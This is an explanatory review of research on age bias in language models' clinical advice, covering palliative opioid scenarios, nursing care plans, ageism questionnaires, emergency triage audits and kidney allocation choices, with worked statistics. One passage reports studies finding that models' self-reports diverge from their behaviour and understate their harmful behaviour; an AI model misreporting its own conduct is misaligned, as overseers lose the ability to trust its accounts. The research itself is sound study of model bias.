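Reasoning before answering helps models reject false claims only a little. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models from late 2025 on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, each phrased in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with supporting evidence. With reasoning on, the models failed to reject between 26% and 42% of false claims, depending on the model. When the user demanded an article, they failed to reject between 37% and 70%.

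These studies used different questions and standards, so their percentages do not form a trend, and none reports results for premises about old age. In 2026, Akhras and colleagues asked GPT-4o all their questions three more times, but only to check whether its answers were stable. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and found that the old and new answers were very similar (0.93 to 0.95, where 1 would be identical). They did not grade the new answers, and an answer could lose the clause about pain being natural and still score as very similar, so the comparison does not show whether the bias remained.

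### Opioids for a dying patient

One pair describes, in a single sentence, a dying patient who has a lot of pain, and asks whether to prescribe opioids. The patient is 30 in one version and 90 in the other. The scenario rules out some of the usual reasons for treating an older patient differently. Both patients are dying and opioids relieve pain quickly, so time to benefit cannot justify withholding them from the 90-year-old.

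A sound answer would recommend opioids at both ages, but the dose and monitoring could reasonably differ. Doctors usually start very old patients on a lower dose, because their bodies clear the drugs more slowly, and watch them more closely for confusion. Unlike a difference in starting dose, a difference in how often the model recommended opioids would suggest ageism.

The paper prints GPT-4o's answers for a White and a Hispanic patient in the same scenario, but not for the two ages. GPT-4o recommended opioids for both patients. For the White patient, it named three drugs and advised the doctor to adjust the dose and watch for side effects. For the Hispanic patient, it discussed cultural factors and fears of addiction, without naming any drugs or giving advice on dosing. All three graders said that the ideal answers should be the same and that the difference showed stereotyping, and two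 also saw potential for withholding.

Age pairs are harder to grade this way. If GPT-4o had advised a lower dose for the 90-year-old, each grader would have had to decide whether the difference was justified. Pfohl and colleagues designed their form to separate pairs that should get the same answer from pairs that should not, but it worked better for the first kind. When graders thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the actual answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, they reported bias at similar rates whether or not the actual answers differed. Pfohl and colleagues concluded that the form needed more work for such cases.

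In 91% of gradings in the palliative care study, the grader judged that the ideal answers should not differ. That figure covers ethnicity and diagnosis as well as age, so it does not show how often the graders accepted age as a reason for different advice.

### The results for age alone

Across all 84 pairs, 26% of gradings found bias (95% confidence interval 20% to 32%). The most common fault was potential for withholding, at 25% of the faults named, followed by failure to mention social causes of inequality, at 23%. The published figures are consistent with about 30 mentions of withholding in 252 gradings, or 12%. The paper does not report how many of these concerned age.

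The supplement to an earlier version of the paper gives separate rates for questions and pairs that involved only one characteristic. The table shows the percentage that each grader judged biased.

| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | All gradings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, ethnicity | 60 | 30 | 15 | 35 |
| Direct questions, age | 25 | 25 | 40 | 30 |
| Direct questions, diagnosis | 35 | 25 | 10 | 23 |
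| Pairs, ethnicity | 44 | 31 | 28 | 34 |
| Pairs, age | 8 | 0 | 50 | 19 |
| Pairs, diagnosis | 8 | 0 | 25 | 11 |

These percentages fit 20 direct questions about age and 12 age pairs, compared with 36 pairs about ethnicity. Of the 65 times that a grader found bias in a pair, 7 concerned age alone, and Grader 3 accounted for 6 of those. A majority of graders found bias in at most one of the 12 age pairs, while at least one grader found it in six or seven. The study's overall rate of 26% is therefore mostly about ethnicity, and its evidence of age bias in the pairs depends almost entirely on one doctor's judgment.

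Akhras and colleagues found no significant difference between age, ethnicity and diagnosis, either in the direct questions (p = 0.73) or in the pairs (p = 0.25). But their test could have detected only a very large difference. They used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the values and compares the sum of the ranks in each group. Their result can be reproduced by treating each grader's rate as a single value, which leaves nine values for the pairs. The rank sums are 21 for ethnicity, 14 for age and 10 for diagnosis, so the test statistic is

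H = 12 / (9 × 10) × (21² + 14² + 10²) / 3 − 3 × 10 ≈ 2.76,

or 2.80 after a correction for ties, which is the published figure. A significant result requires an H of about 6, and the highest possible value with nine numbers in three equal groups is 7.2. The three groups would have had to be almost completely separate to pass. The study therefore does not show that GPT-4o was equally biased about all three characteristics.

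### Disagreement among the graders

The graders' agreement on whether the ideal answers should differ looks poor, with a kappa of 0.15. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

All three graders said that the answers should not differ in 67 of the 84 pairs (79.8%), which means that any two of them agreed about 86.5% of the time. But they gave this response so often, in about 91.3% of gradings, that chance alone would have produced agreement 84.1% of the time:

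κ = (0.865 − 0.841) / (1 − 0.841) ≈ 0.15.

Pfohl and colleagues point out that measures like kappa can be low despite high agreement when most ratings fall into one category. The low kappa on this question is therefore not a serious problem for the study.

The disagreement about which pairs showed bias is more serious. At least one of the three doctors found bias in 57% of pairs, but at least two did in only 15%. Individually, they found bias in 23%, 15% and 39% of pairs. If each had picked pairs at random at those rates, at least one would have picked 60% of pairs and at least two would have picked 16%, almost the same as the real results. The published rates imply that all three found bias in only four pairs, including the one about the Hispanic patient, compared with about one expected by chance.

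The graders agreed more on the direct questions. At least one grader found bias in 55% of those answers, whereas the figure would have been 70% if each grader had picked answers at random. A false premise in the question is probably easier to recognise than a suspicious difference between two reasonable answers.

Akhras and colleagues acknowledge the low agreement and suggest that the forms may be hard to apply, or that doctors trained in different countries may see bias differently. They argue that an answer deserves concern if any trained clinician finds it biased, because doctors with different thresholds will read the same answers in practice. This is a reasonable way to choose answers for closer review, but the rate of bias it gives rises with the number of graders. If ten doctors each picked 26% of pairs at random, 95% of the pairs would be picked at least once.

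How much bias a study finds also depends on who grades the answers. In the study by Pfohl and colleagues, a majority of physicians found bias in fewer than 2% of answers, compared with 8% for experts in health equity and 21% for members of the public. Younger members of the public reported bias more often than older ones. A panel that included older patients might judge the age pairs differently from three doctors, although the answers in the Pfohl study were not specifically about ageing.

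More detailed scenarios might reduce the disagreement slightly. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether a chatbot's answer met a given standard. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to the odds of disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds by about 2.5 but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding the 90-year-old's kidney function and current medicines would probably not bring the graders close to agreement.

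### Whether doctors would do better

Akhras and colleagues also argue that GPT-4o's bias should not be judged against an imaginary unbiased doctor. They cite a review that found implicit biases about race, gender and age among physicians, and an experiment in which actors posing as patients with cancer pain visited doctors unannounced. In the experiment, doctors with stronger implicit racial bias prescribed opioids less often to Black patients and more often to White ones.

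That experiment concerned race, and no doctors answered the palliative care questions, so the study cannot show whether GPT-4o is more or less ageist than doctors are. Pfohl and colleagues did compare a model with doctors, on ordinary health questions. Physicians rated Med-PaLM 2's answer as less biased than a doctor's in 9% of comparisons, and health equity experts did so in 41%. Both groups usually saw no difference, but when they saw one, they favoured the model more often. The experts' main reason was that the doctors' answers left out some groups of patients. Researchers could make the same comparison for age by having palliative care doctors answer the 12 age pairs and mixing their answers with a model's, so that the graders would not know which were which.

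## Nursing plans and the assumption that older patients need more help

The voice experiment raised the worry that older patients might miss treatment. Protective ageism can lead to the opposite mistake of giving them help they don't need, which is harder to notice because each piece of advice looks kind. This mistake matters in nursing plans, which cover how staff talk to a patient, whom else they involve and how much they let the patient decide.

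### One failed needle and 9,600 care plans

Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, wrote a vignette about a heart patient who needs a drip and asked GPT-4 for a nursing care plan. In the vignette, the nurse can't find the vein, and the patient becomes upset and insults the nurse. The researchers varied the patient's sex (two options), age (four), home (urban or rural), income (three levels) and education (two), which made 96 profiles. They ran each profile 100 times on 29 and 30 August 2025. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and was already old by then.

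The age bands were 18 to 29, 30 to 49, 50 to 64, and 65 and over, with 2,400 plans for each. Two researchers read about 1,000 plans and identified eight recurring themes, then recorded whether each theme appeared in each of the 9,600 plans. Communication and emotional support appeared in almost every plan at every age, but other themes varied.

Bai and colleagues report these differences as relative risks. A relative risk is the rate in one group divided by the rate in another. Suppose 81 of 100 plans for an older patient suggest involving the family, compared with 50 of 100 for a younger one:

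relative risk = 0.81 / 0.50 = 1.62.

The rates for the age groups here differ by 31 percentage points. Rates of 8.1% and 5% would give the same relative risk but differ by only about 3 points, so a relative risk means little without the underlying rates.

| Theme | Share of all plans | Relative risk at 65 and over | 95% confidence interval | Estimated age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family support | 72.8% | 1.62 | 1.56 to 1.68 | +31 to +38 points |
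| Pain and medication management | 47.9% | 1.33 | 1.26 to 1.41 | +13 to +15 points |
| Nurse training and review of the event | 39.3% | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.84 | −9 to −10 points |

The last column is an estimate, because the main text of the paper gives neither the rate for each age band nor the band that served as the comparison. It assumes that the oldest patients and the comparison group were at opposite ends of the four bands. For family support, if r is the rate in the comparison group, the oldest patients' rate is 1.62r and the other two lie between them. The four rates must average 72.8%, so

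r + 3 × 1.62r ≥ 4 × 0.728, which gives r ≥ 0.50.

No rate can exceed 100%, so r is also at most 1 / 1.62, or about 0.62. The gap, 0.62r, is therefore between 31 and 38 percentage points.

With so many answers, chance is a very unlikely explanation for these gaps, but they all come from one vignette.

Longer plans have room for more themes, so length might explain some of the increase in family support and pain management. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality of LLM-Generated Nursing Care* (2025), measured length and found that middle-aged patients got the shortest plans. However, greater length would not explain why the plans for the oldest patients mentioned nurse training less often.

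Two heart nurses, each with more than 15 years of experience, then rated 500 of the plans from 1 to 5. Compared with plans for patients aged 30 to 49, plans for those aged 65 and over scored 0.10 points higher for completeness (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.21), 0.09 lower for how well they would work in practice (−0.20 to 0.02) and 0.03 lower for safety (−0.14 to 0.08). None of these differences is statistically significant, and the intervals rule out gaps much larger than 0.2 points. The same ratings showed a 0.34-point gap in safety between plans for men and women, so a gap of similar size between these age groups would probably have been detected.

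The ratings are good evidence that GPT-4 did not write worse plans for the oldest patients, at least by these nurses' standards. They are weak evidence against protective ageism, because the nurses did not rate whether a plan treated the patient as dependent. A nurse who assumes that older patients need their families might even give a plan a higher score for involving the family.

### Sensible care or protective ageism

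There are good reasons to pay more attention to some of these themes when the patient is 75 rather than 28. Older patients usually take more medicines, so part of the increase in the theme that combines pain with medication may be extra checks for drug interactions. Relatives can help a patient who has trouble hearing or remembering explanations. They can also tell the staff whether the outburst is out of character, which matters because sudden confusion in an older hospital patient can be a sign of serious illness.

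The vignette, as Bai and colleagues summarise it, does not mention poor hearing, memory problems or confusion. The patient has an obvious reason to be angry. A plan that brings in the family but does not address the nurse's technique treats the anger as a sign that the patient needs support, when it may be a fair complaint. Such a plan also makes the hospital less likely to learn from the failed attempt.

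Older people's veins can be fragile, so GPT-4 may have attributed the missed vein to the patient's body rather than to the nurse. But difficult veins are a reason for more training. The results for other groups also make a medical explanation less convincing. Plans mentioned nurse training less often for women (relative risk 0.86) and rural patients (0.78), and family support more often for rural patients (1.23) and less educated patients (1.10). Living in a rural area is not a medical reason to review a missed vein less carefully. GPT-4 seems to have associated several kinds of patient with needing help from relatives, and age had the largest reported effect.

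There is some evidence that unneeded help can be harmful. In *Benevolent Ageism*, Sublett and Bisconti (2019) surveyed 150 people aged 65 and over and found that protective ageism predicted depression even after controlling for hostile ageism. The survey can't show which came first, since depressed people may attract more help or resent it more.

The form of the help also matters. *Undermining Older Adults’ Autonomy in the Name of Help* (Chen and Zhang, 2024) asked 89 younger adults about paternalistic help, such as drawing up a strict meal plan, and help that left the person in charge, such as offering dietary advice with reasons. The participants believed that older people would accept paternalistic help more readily than younger people would. The nursing study recorded only whether a theme appeared, so "ask whether she would like her son to come" and "call her son to calm her down" could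 both count as family support, even though only the second takes the decision away from her.

### What the vignette would have to state

A vignette that tests for protective ageism could state that the patient thinks clearly, hears well, lives independently and had never reacted this way until a needle attempt failed. It could give the same pain score and list of medicines at every age. It should state whether any relatives are nearby and whether the patient wants them involved.

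If the gap in family support disappeared, GPT-4 had probably been using the patient's age to fill in missing information. That would still be a problem when real notes are brief, but a nurse could fix it by adding detail. If the model still suggested calling the family of a 75-year-old who had asked staff not to, but respected the same request from a 28-year-old, protective ageism would be the most likely explanation.

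The account of the failed attempt also needs more detail. Bai and colleagues say the scenario involves several failed attempts, but the example prompt in their paper has only one. A clearer vignette would give the number of attempts, the condition of the patient's veins and what the nurse did. If the veins were easy to see and the nurse had skipped a standard step, there would be equally strong reason to review the event at any age. The researchers could then change only the condition of the veins, to check whether the model attributes the failure to the patient's body when the veins justify it and not just when the patient is old.

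### Questionnaires about older people

Other researchers have tested models for ageism with questionnaires designed for people. One of these, the Ambivalent Ageism Scale, separates hostile ageism from protective ageism. Its protective items cover unwanted help and the assumption that older people need protecting or help with thinking, according to *Expanding Benevolent Ageism* (Sublett and Bisconti, 2019). Both reflect a common stereotype of older people as warm but not very competent, which *Ageism in the time of COVID-19* links to pity and paternalism.

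Zhang, Ren and Song (2024), in *Age-Related Value Orientations in Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of ageism in six models that are now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Llama 2, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. The models expressed less of the hostile kind than people did but a similar amount of the protective kind. This fits the nursing plans, which showed no hostility towards older patients but involved their families more often.

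However, the models in that study rated older people as both warm and competent. In *A comparative study of age-related stereotypes*, Hong and Choi (2026) asked GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model in November 2025 to describe the personality of people aged 10 to 90. Both models described people of 60 and over as warmer but less competent than younger people, which is the usual stereotype. The two studies used different models and different questions, and either could explain the disagreement.

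A model's protective ageism may also influence its users. Zhang and colleagues had 80 younger adults discuss ageing with either a model or a person. Both presented statements that expressed protective ageism and described older people as competent. The model had more influence than the person on participants' attitudes and their willingness to help older people. The published summary does not give the size of the difference.

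ChatGPT's low score on a geriatric attitude scale is another result that looks much worse than it is. In *Does ChatGPT Have Ageism?* (Cheng, 2024), ChatGPT rated 6 positive and 10 negative statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It averaged 2.68, while medical students and doctors in training had averaged 3.77 in earlier studies. A higher score should mean a better attitude, but ChatGPT agreed with the positive statements (averaging 4.1) and rejected the negative ones (averaging 1.8).

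The low total probably comes from a scoring mistake. As *Medical students’ attitudes towards older persons*, a review, explains, researchers reverse the negative items before calculating the total, so that strongly rejecting an insult counts as 5 instead of 1. Without reversal, ChatGPT's average would be

(6 × 4.1 + 10 × 1.8) / 16 ≈ 2.66,

which is almost exactly the published figure. With reversal, 1.8 becomes 6 − 1.8 = 4.2, and the average is

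(6 × 4.1 + 10 × 4.2) / 16 ≈ 4.16.

ChatGPT therefore seems to have scored above the clinicians. Cheng (2025), in *ChatGPT’s Attitude, Knowledge, and Clinical Application in Geriatrics Practice and Education*, reports nearly the same scores for GPT-3.5 and concludes that it showed less age bias than trainees. This conclusion matches the corrected total and the favourable score that GPT-4o later received from Cheng and Vinge. The evidence is still thin, because Cheng gave GPT-3.5 the questionnaire only four times, one of which produced comments instead of ratings, and the clinicians had answered it many years earlier.

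### Why a good score may not mean good advice

A respondent who shows protective ageism can still score high on this scale, and the ageism can even raise the score. *Transcultural adaptation and validation of a French version* quotes one of the positive statements, which is about having more sympathy for elderly patients than for younger ones. Agreeing with it improves the score, although the nursing study was trying to detect whether patients are treated differently because of their age.

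Questionnaires miss the same problem in nurses. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Discrimination Against Older Adults and Related Behaviors Among Nurses*, surveyed 359 hospital nurses in Taiwan about their attitudes and behaviour. Nurses with more ageist attitudes reported more hostile or neglectful behaviour towards older people (correlation 0.42), but not more patronising behaviour that seems courteous (−0.06). Choosing nurses by their attitude scores would therefore do little to reduce the patronising behaviour, which was the more common of the two.

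A further problem with models is that their descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to what they do. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 realistic requests for advice, each with one possible course of action that fit the original statement and one that went against it. Across 25 models, agreement with the statements was a poor predictor of the advice. For example, models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option.

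Other tests found similar gaps between models' self-reports and their behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct reports about their own behaviour had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' ratings of their own wordiness correlated only weakly (0.12) with the number of words they wrote. The confidence interval runs from −0.23 to 0.47, so a moderate link is still possible.

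None of these three studies focused on age, and the gap between self-reports and behaviour may depend on the test. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that the two match in some conditions and not in others. Earlier researchers often used broad personality questionnaires and tested behaviour in a separate session. A specific question, such as whether staff should call an older patient's family without asking the patient, might predict a care plan better than a general one about whether old people are pleasant.

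A model may also reject prejudice when a question is obviously about prejudice but show it when the question is not. Developers train models to avoid offensive statements, so a model will usually disagree that treating chronically ill old patients is hopeless, a statement on Cheng's scale. A request for a care plan is not obviously about prejudice. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (Liang and Mahmoud, 2025) compared two less direct tests of GPT-4 in five languages. Age showed the least bias of any category when GPT-4 answered questions about people in short scenarios, but the most when it sorted words into pairs. Sorting words is very different from planning nursing care, but the result shows that a model can do well on one test of age bias and badly on another.

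Newer models still associate old age with needing help, at least in fiction. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 write 594 short stories about everyday subjects such as online banking and making friends. In about 55% of the stories written for an older adult, someone younger helped the main character, while someone of the same age helped in 8%. Sometimes the helper took over, as when a daughter decided to renovate her father's home for his safety. Older characters solved the main problem themselves in 46% of stories and younger ones in 57%, but the difference was not significant.

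Researchers could combine these approaches by turning the protective items of the Ambivalent Ageism Scale into nursing cases, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did with other traits. In each case, the model would choose between asking the patient and deciding for them, and the patient would be 45 in one version and 85 in the other. Giving the same models the original questionnaire would show whether their scores predict which patients they consult.

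## Emergency triage and the age of the patient

Triage is the quick assessment, usually by a nurse, that decides how soon each patient in an emergency department sees a doctor. Unlike the allocation of scarce organs, it does not normally decide who goes without treatment. Earlier experiments raised the worry that models would do less for older patients, but in triage there is often good reason to see an older patient sooner than a younger one with the same complaint.

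### The five levels

The most common system in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, summarise its levels as follows:

| Level | Patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs immediate life-saving treatment |
| 2 | High-risk situation, altered mental state, or severe pain or distress |
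| 3 | Stable, likely to need two or more resources, such as blood tests and a scan |
| 4 | Stable, likely to need one resource |
| 5 | Stable, likely to need none |

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the patient needs, and overtriage means the opposite.

The choice between levels 2 and 3 depends partly on the nurse's overall impression, and older patients can look less ill than they are. An 85-year-old with pneumonia may have no fever, and one having a heart attack may feel weak but have no chest pain. Some heart drugs slow the pulse, which can hide the effect of internal bleeding. Older patients also tend to have less physical reserve, so the same infection can become dangerous sooner.

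Old age can therefore make triage more urgent and treatment less intensive for the same patient. Suppose a 45-year-old and an 85-year-old arrive with vague abdominal pain and normal vital signs. A nurse might reasonably choose level 3 for the younger patient and level 2 for the older one, whose pain is more likely to have a dangerous cause. If a scan shows that both need an operation, the surgeon may have more reason to hesitate to operate on the 85-year-old.

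### How often people underrate older patients

*Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) examined 418,025 emergency visits to one US hospital between 2011 and 2019. It defined a critical outcome as death in the hospital or entry into intensive care within 24 hours. Patients aged 80 and over had 1.96 times as many critical outcomes as would be expected for patients aged 18 to 64 with the same triage levels.

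The levels were also less accurate at separating the oldest patients who had a critical outcome from those who did not. Nguyen measured this with the C statistic, the chance that a patient with a critical outcome had received a more urgent level than a patient without one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The C statistic was 0.818 at ages 18 to 64 and 0.754 at 80 and over. The difference shrank from 0.065 to 0.040 when Nguyen compared patients who had arrived in the same way.

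Undertriage does not explain all of the extra risk, since some older patients die of complications that earlier treatment would not have prevented. But the figure could also understate how ill older patients were. If doctors admit fewer people over 80 to intensive care, as they did in the Swedish COVID-19 study, fewer very ill patients count as having a critical outcome.

Other research on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) in older adults is mixed. *Effect of age adjustment on two triage methods* cites one study in which ESI identified fewer than half of the older adults who needed life-saving procedures, and two others that found it valid for older adults but with a risk of undertriage. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* classified 16,426 of 96,071 initial ratings in Brazil (17%) as wrong, and advanced age was among the predictors of error. Doctors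 set the correct level at the end of each visit, using information the nurse could not have had.

### What the large audits varied

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), the best-known audit of models in emergency care, did not vary the patient's age in its first version. It gave nine models 500 invented cases, each with one version that had no social description and 23 that named a gender identity, race, sexual orientation or social circumstance such as homelessness. A patient with severe chest pain, for example, was 70 in all 24 versions.

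The published study expanded this to 1,000 cases, 32 backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The study's main results concern income, housing, race, gender identity and sexual orientation. Models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

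Triage urgency changed little in the 2024 version, by an average of at most 2.3% for any model, compared with up to 25% for mental health assessment. In a newer test, *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* put the same kind of questions to OpenEvidence, the service for clinicians, and found it consistent on triage, tests and treatment but not on mental health screening.

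These results provide little evidence about age, and the method would need changes to test its effect. The models rated each case only as urgent or non-urgent, so a move from level 3 to level 2 might not show. Omar and colleagues also averaged the answers on triage, testing and treatment into one "invasiveness" score. If a model sensibly recommended seeing an 85-year-old sooner but treating the patient less intensively, the two changes would partly cancel out.

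Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, gave 12 models 100 invented emergency cases, each in one version with no social description and 33 versions with different ones. They asked five yes-or-no questions about each version and repeated the process ten times, which produced 2.04 million answers. The main results cover race, gender identity, housing and income, but not age. Models referred homeless patients for mental health care 7.7 percentage points less often than patients with no description, although the 2024 audit had found the opposite. The differences were smaller when the case gave clearer diagnostic information.

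Dizziness would be a useful complaint for testing how models respond to a patient's age, because stroke, one of its dangerous causes, becomes more common with age. A model should probably recommend a brain scan more readily for a dizzy 85-year-old than for a dizzy 25-year-old, unless the examination clearly points to an inner-ear cause.

Other recent studies also don't test the effect of age. Gourabathina and colleagues varied gender and tone in their September 2026 triage benchmark. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested six models on exam questions, adding a sentence with the patient's race and sex. The sentence also gave an age, which was the patient's own if the question began with it and otherwise 45, even for a newborn. Aljohani and colleagues tested children's triage with many added details, from insurance to crowding, but not age.

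In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) varied only sex and race. They assumed that neither should affect a patient's triage level, since ESI guidelines give no explicit rules based on demographics, but that assumption would not hold for age. In *AI Triage in Primary Care*, Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) note that few studies report how accurate AI triage is at different ages.

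### Women and men in three age bands

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, compared age bands, but their experiment varied the patient's gender, not age. They built 9,346 pairs of vignettes from real emergency records. The two versions in each pair had the same age, complaint, vital signs and medicines but a different gender and first name. Five models assigned each version an ESI level.

The table shows how many times the woman received the less urgent level for each time the man did. A ratio of 1 means neither sex was at a disadvantage overall.

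| Model | 18 to 44 | 45 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.87 | 2.90 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 1.66 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.68 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.89 |

In DeepSeek-V3.1, the disadvantage to women peaked at ages 45 to 64, when the woman received the less urgent level in about 8.8% of pairs and the man in 3.1%. In Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 Nano, it was largest at 65 and over. DeepSeek's ratio fell after 64, although Young and Matthews write at one point that the disadvantage increased with age in all three models.

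They give no confidence intervals for the age bands. The published rates imply roughly 3,000 pairs in each band. With that many pairs, DeepSeek's ratio would be between about 2.3 and 3.7 at ages 45 to 64 and between about 1.6 and 2.5 at 65 and over. These ranges overlap, so the peak could be partly due to chance. Gemini's rise from 0.91 to 2.13 is too large to be explained by chance.

Young and Matthews suggest that models may attribute an older woman's symptoms to something harmless, such as muscle pain or anxiety, more readily than an older man's, but they did not test this. Differences in the mix of complaints between age bands could also explain some of the pattern. DeepSeek's ratio was 9.1 for chest pain and 2.15 overall, so an age band with more chest pain would tend to have a higher ratio even if age itself made no difference.

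None of these ratios measures the effect of age, because both patients in a pair are the same age. A model could undertriage every older patient without changing the result, as in *CliniCAST*, the triage test with recorded voices.

Young and Matthews also conclude that part of DeepSeek's bias against women operates through age, but the two ratios they rely on come from different comparisons. The ratio was 1.25 when they removed the name and gender but kept the age, and compared each altered case with its original. It was 1.00 when they removed the age too, but this time they compared the two altered versions of a pair with each other, which should have been identical once the name, gender and age were gone. Chance alone would produce a ratio near 1 between identical texts, however the model responds to age.

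The second comparison gives a useful estimate of noise. DeepSeek assigned different triage levels to 11.9% of these apparently identical pairs, almost the same as the 12.0% when it could see the patient's gender. Most of its changes were therefore probably noise, and the bias appeared in the direction of the changes rather than in how often they occurred.

Young and Matthews measured accuracy by comparing the models' triage levels with those that nurses had assigned. Their records came from the same database as Nguyen's, so a high score would partly reflect agreement with levels that understate older patients' risk.

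### The closest tests of age

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) comes closest to a test that changes only the patient's age. The researchers gave three models the same symptoms while varying the patient's gender and age. Among younger patients, the models treated women's cases as less urgent than men's because they often diagnosed the women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain that mainly affects women of childbearing age. For 65-year-olds, they recommended the emergency department in 90% to 100% of cases for both sexes.

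The models had switched to diagnoses that fit a 65-year-old, such as temporal arteritis, an inflammation of arteries in the head that can cause blindness. For women, a higher age therefore raised urgency for a sound medical reason. But the test covered only one pattern of symptoms, so it doesn't show what models do with vague symptoms, where nurses are more likely to underestimate how urgently older patients need care. Rates were also already near 100% at 65, so the test could hardly show a further rise at 85.

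In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, a model read notes about two real children and chose which one needed more urgent care, and it favored the younger patient. When one was an infant and the other an adolescent, it was right nearly 90% of the time if the infant was the more urgent case, but only about half the time if the adolescent was. The children differed in more than age, so the study did not isolate the effect of age. A preference for infants also does not predict how a model would treat an 85-year-old.

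### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have changed only the patient's age to 80 or more in adult emergency cases and compared the triage levels. *EQUITRIAGE* contains most of the data needed for a first attempt. Its two altered conditions differ mainly in whether the model sees the patient's age, so researchers could check whether stating the age made DeepSeek's rating more or less urgent for patients over 80.

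A full experiment would keep vital signs, medicines, frailty and daily functioning the same at 45 and 85. Emergency doctors and specialists in older patients would decide beforehand how the level should change. They might expect something like this:

| Case | Sound change from 45 to 85 |
|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | None, level 1 at both ages |
| Vague abdominal pain, normal vital signs | Same level or more urgent |
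| Blow to the head in a fall, patient alert | Same level or more urgent |
| Request for a repeat prescription | None, level 5 at both ages |

The result for each pair would be

shift = ESI level at 85 − ESI level at 45,

so a negative number means that the model rated the older patient as more urgent. Researchers should report the shift for each kind of case, because an average of zero could combine sensible urgency about head injuries with undertriage of abdominal pain. Chance would not be a serious obstacle. If noise alone moved 12% of pairs by one level, the standard error of the average shift over 1,000 pairs would be √(0.12 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011 levels.

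Researchers should also ask the models, in a separate prompt, how to treat each patient once the diagnosis is known. A model might give an 85-year-old a less urgent triage level because it predicts that doctors will limit treatment later, which would confuse the triage decision with the treatment decision. Researchers could test for this by adding a sentence to some versions saying that the patient wants full treatment. If that sentence made the triage level more urgent at 85 but not at 45, the older patient's original level probably reflected a prediction that they would receive less care.

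Triage nurses could rate the same cases, with each nurse seeing only one age per case. Their ratings would show whether a model underrates older patients more or less than nurses do, and the doctors' expectations would show whether either set of ratings is right.

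## Choosing between a younger and an older patient for one kidney

A donated kidney can go to only one person, whereas an emergency department eventually treats almost everyone its nurses triage. In the US, 10.7% of adults on the kidney waiting list during 2024 had been waiting for five years or longer, according to the annual report of the national transplant network and registry, OPTN/SRTR.

When two patients need the same kidney, helping one means refusing the other. By contrast, a model that recommends surgery too rarely to 85-year-olds could improve its advice without taking anything from a 45-year-old. Showing that the older patient would benefit from the kidney does not settle the choice, because the younger one would benefit too. A model that ignores age has an age gap of zero when advising one patient at a time, but when choosing between two otherwise identical patients, it would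 pick each of them half the time or suggest drawing lots.

### Fourteen pairs of patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from 2024 and 2025 the same choices that earlier researchers had given to people. According to the instructions, the operation almost always succeeds, and the patient not chosen will stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. Each description gave the patient's age (18, 32, 55 or 90), drinks per day before diagnosis (0 to 2) and number of dependent children (0 to 2). The two patients differed in one of these details in nine of the 14 pairs, and in more than one in the other five. Each model went through all 14 pairs 60 times and could see its earlier answers from the same round.

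Three pairs of patients differed only in age: 18 against 32, 18 against 55, and 32 against 55. Most people favoured the younger patient. Eight of the nine models did so in all 180 of their answers. The published table for the ninth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, conflicts with the paper's text. The same eight models always chose a 32-year-old who had two drinks a day over a 90-year-old who did not drink.

Models sometimes favored a parent over a younger patient without children when the age gap was smaller. Between an 18-year-old with no children and a 32-year-old with two, six of the eight models usually chose the 18-year-old, but Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the parent in 97% of answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 83%. When the parent was 55 and also drank, all eight models chose the 18-year-old at least 93% of the time.

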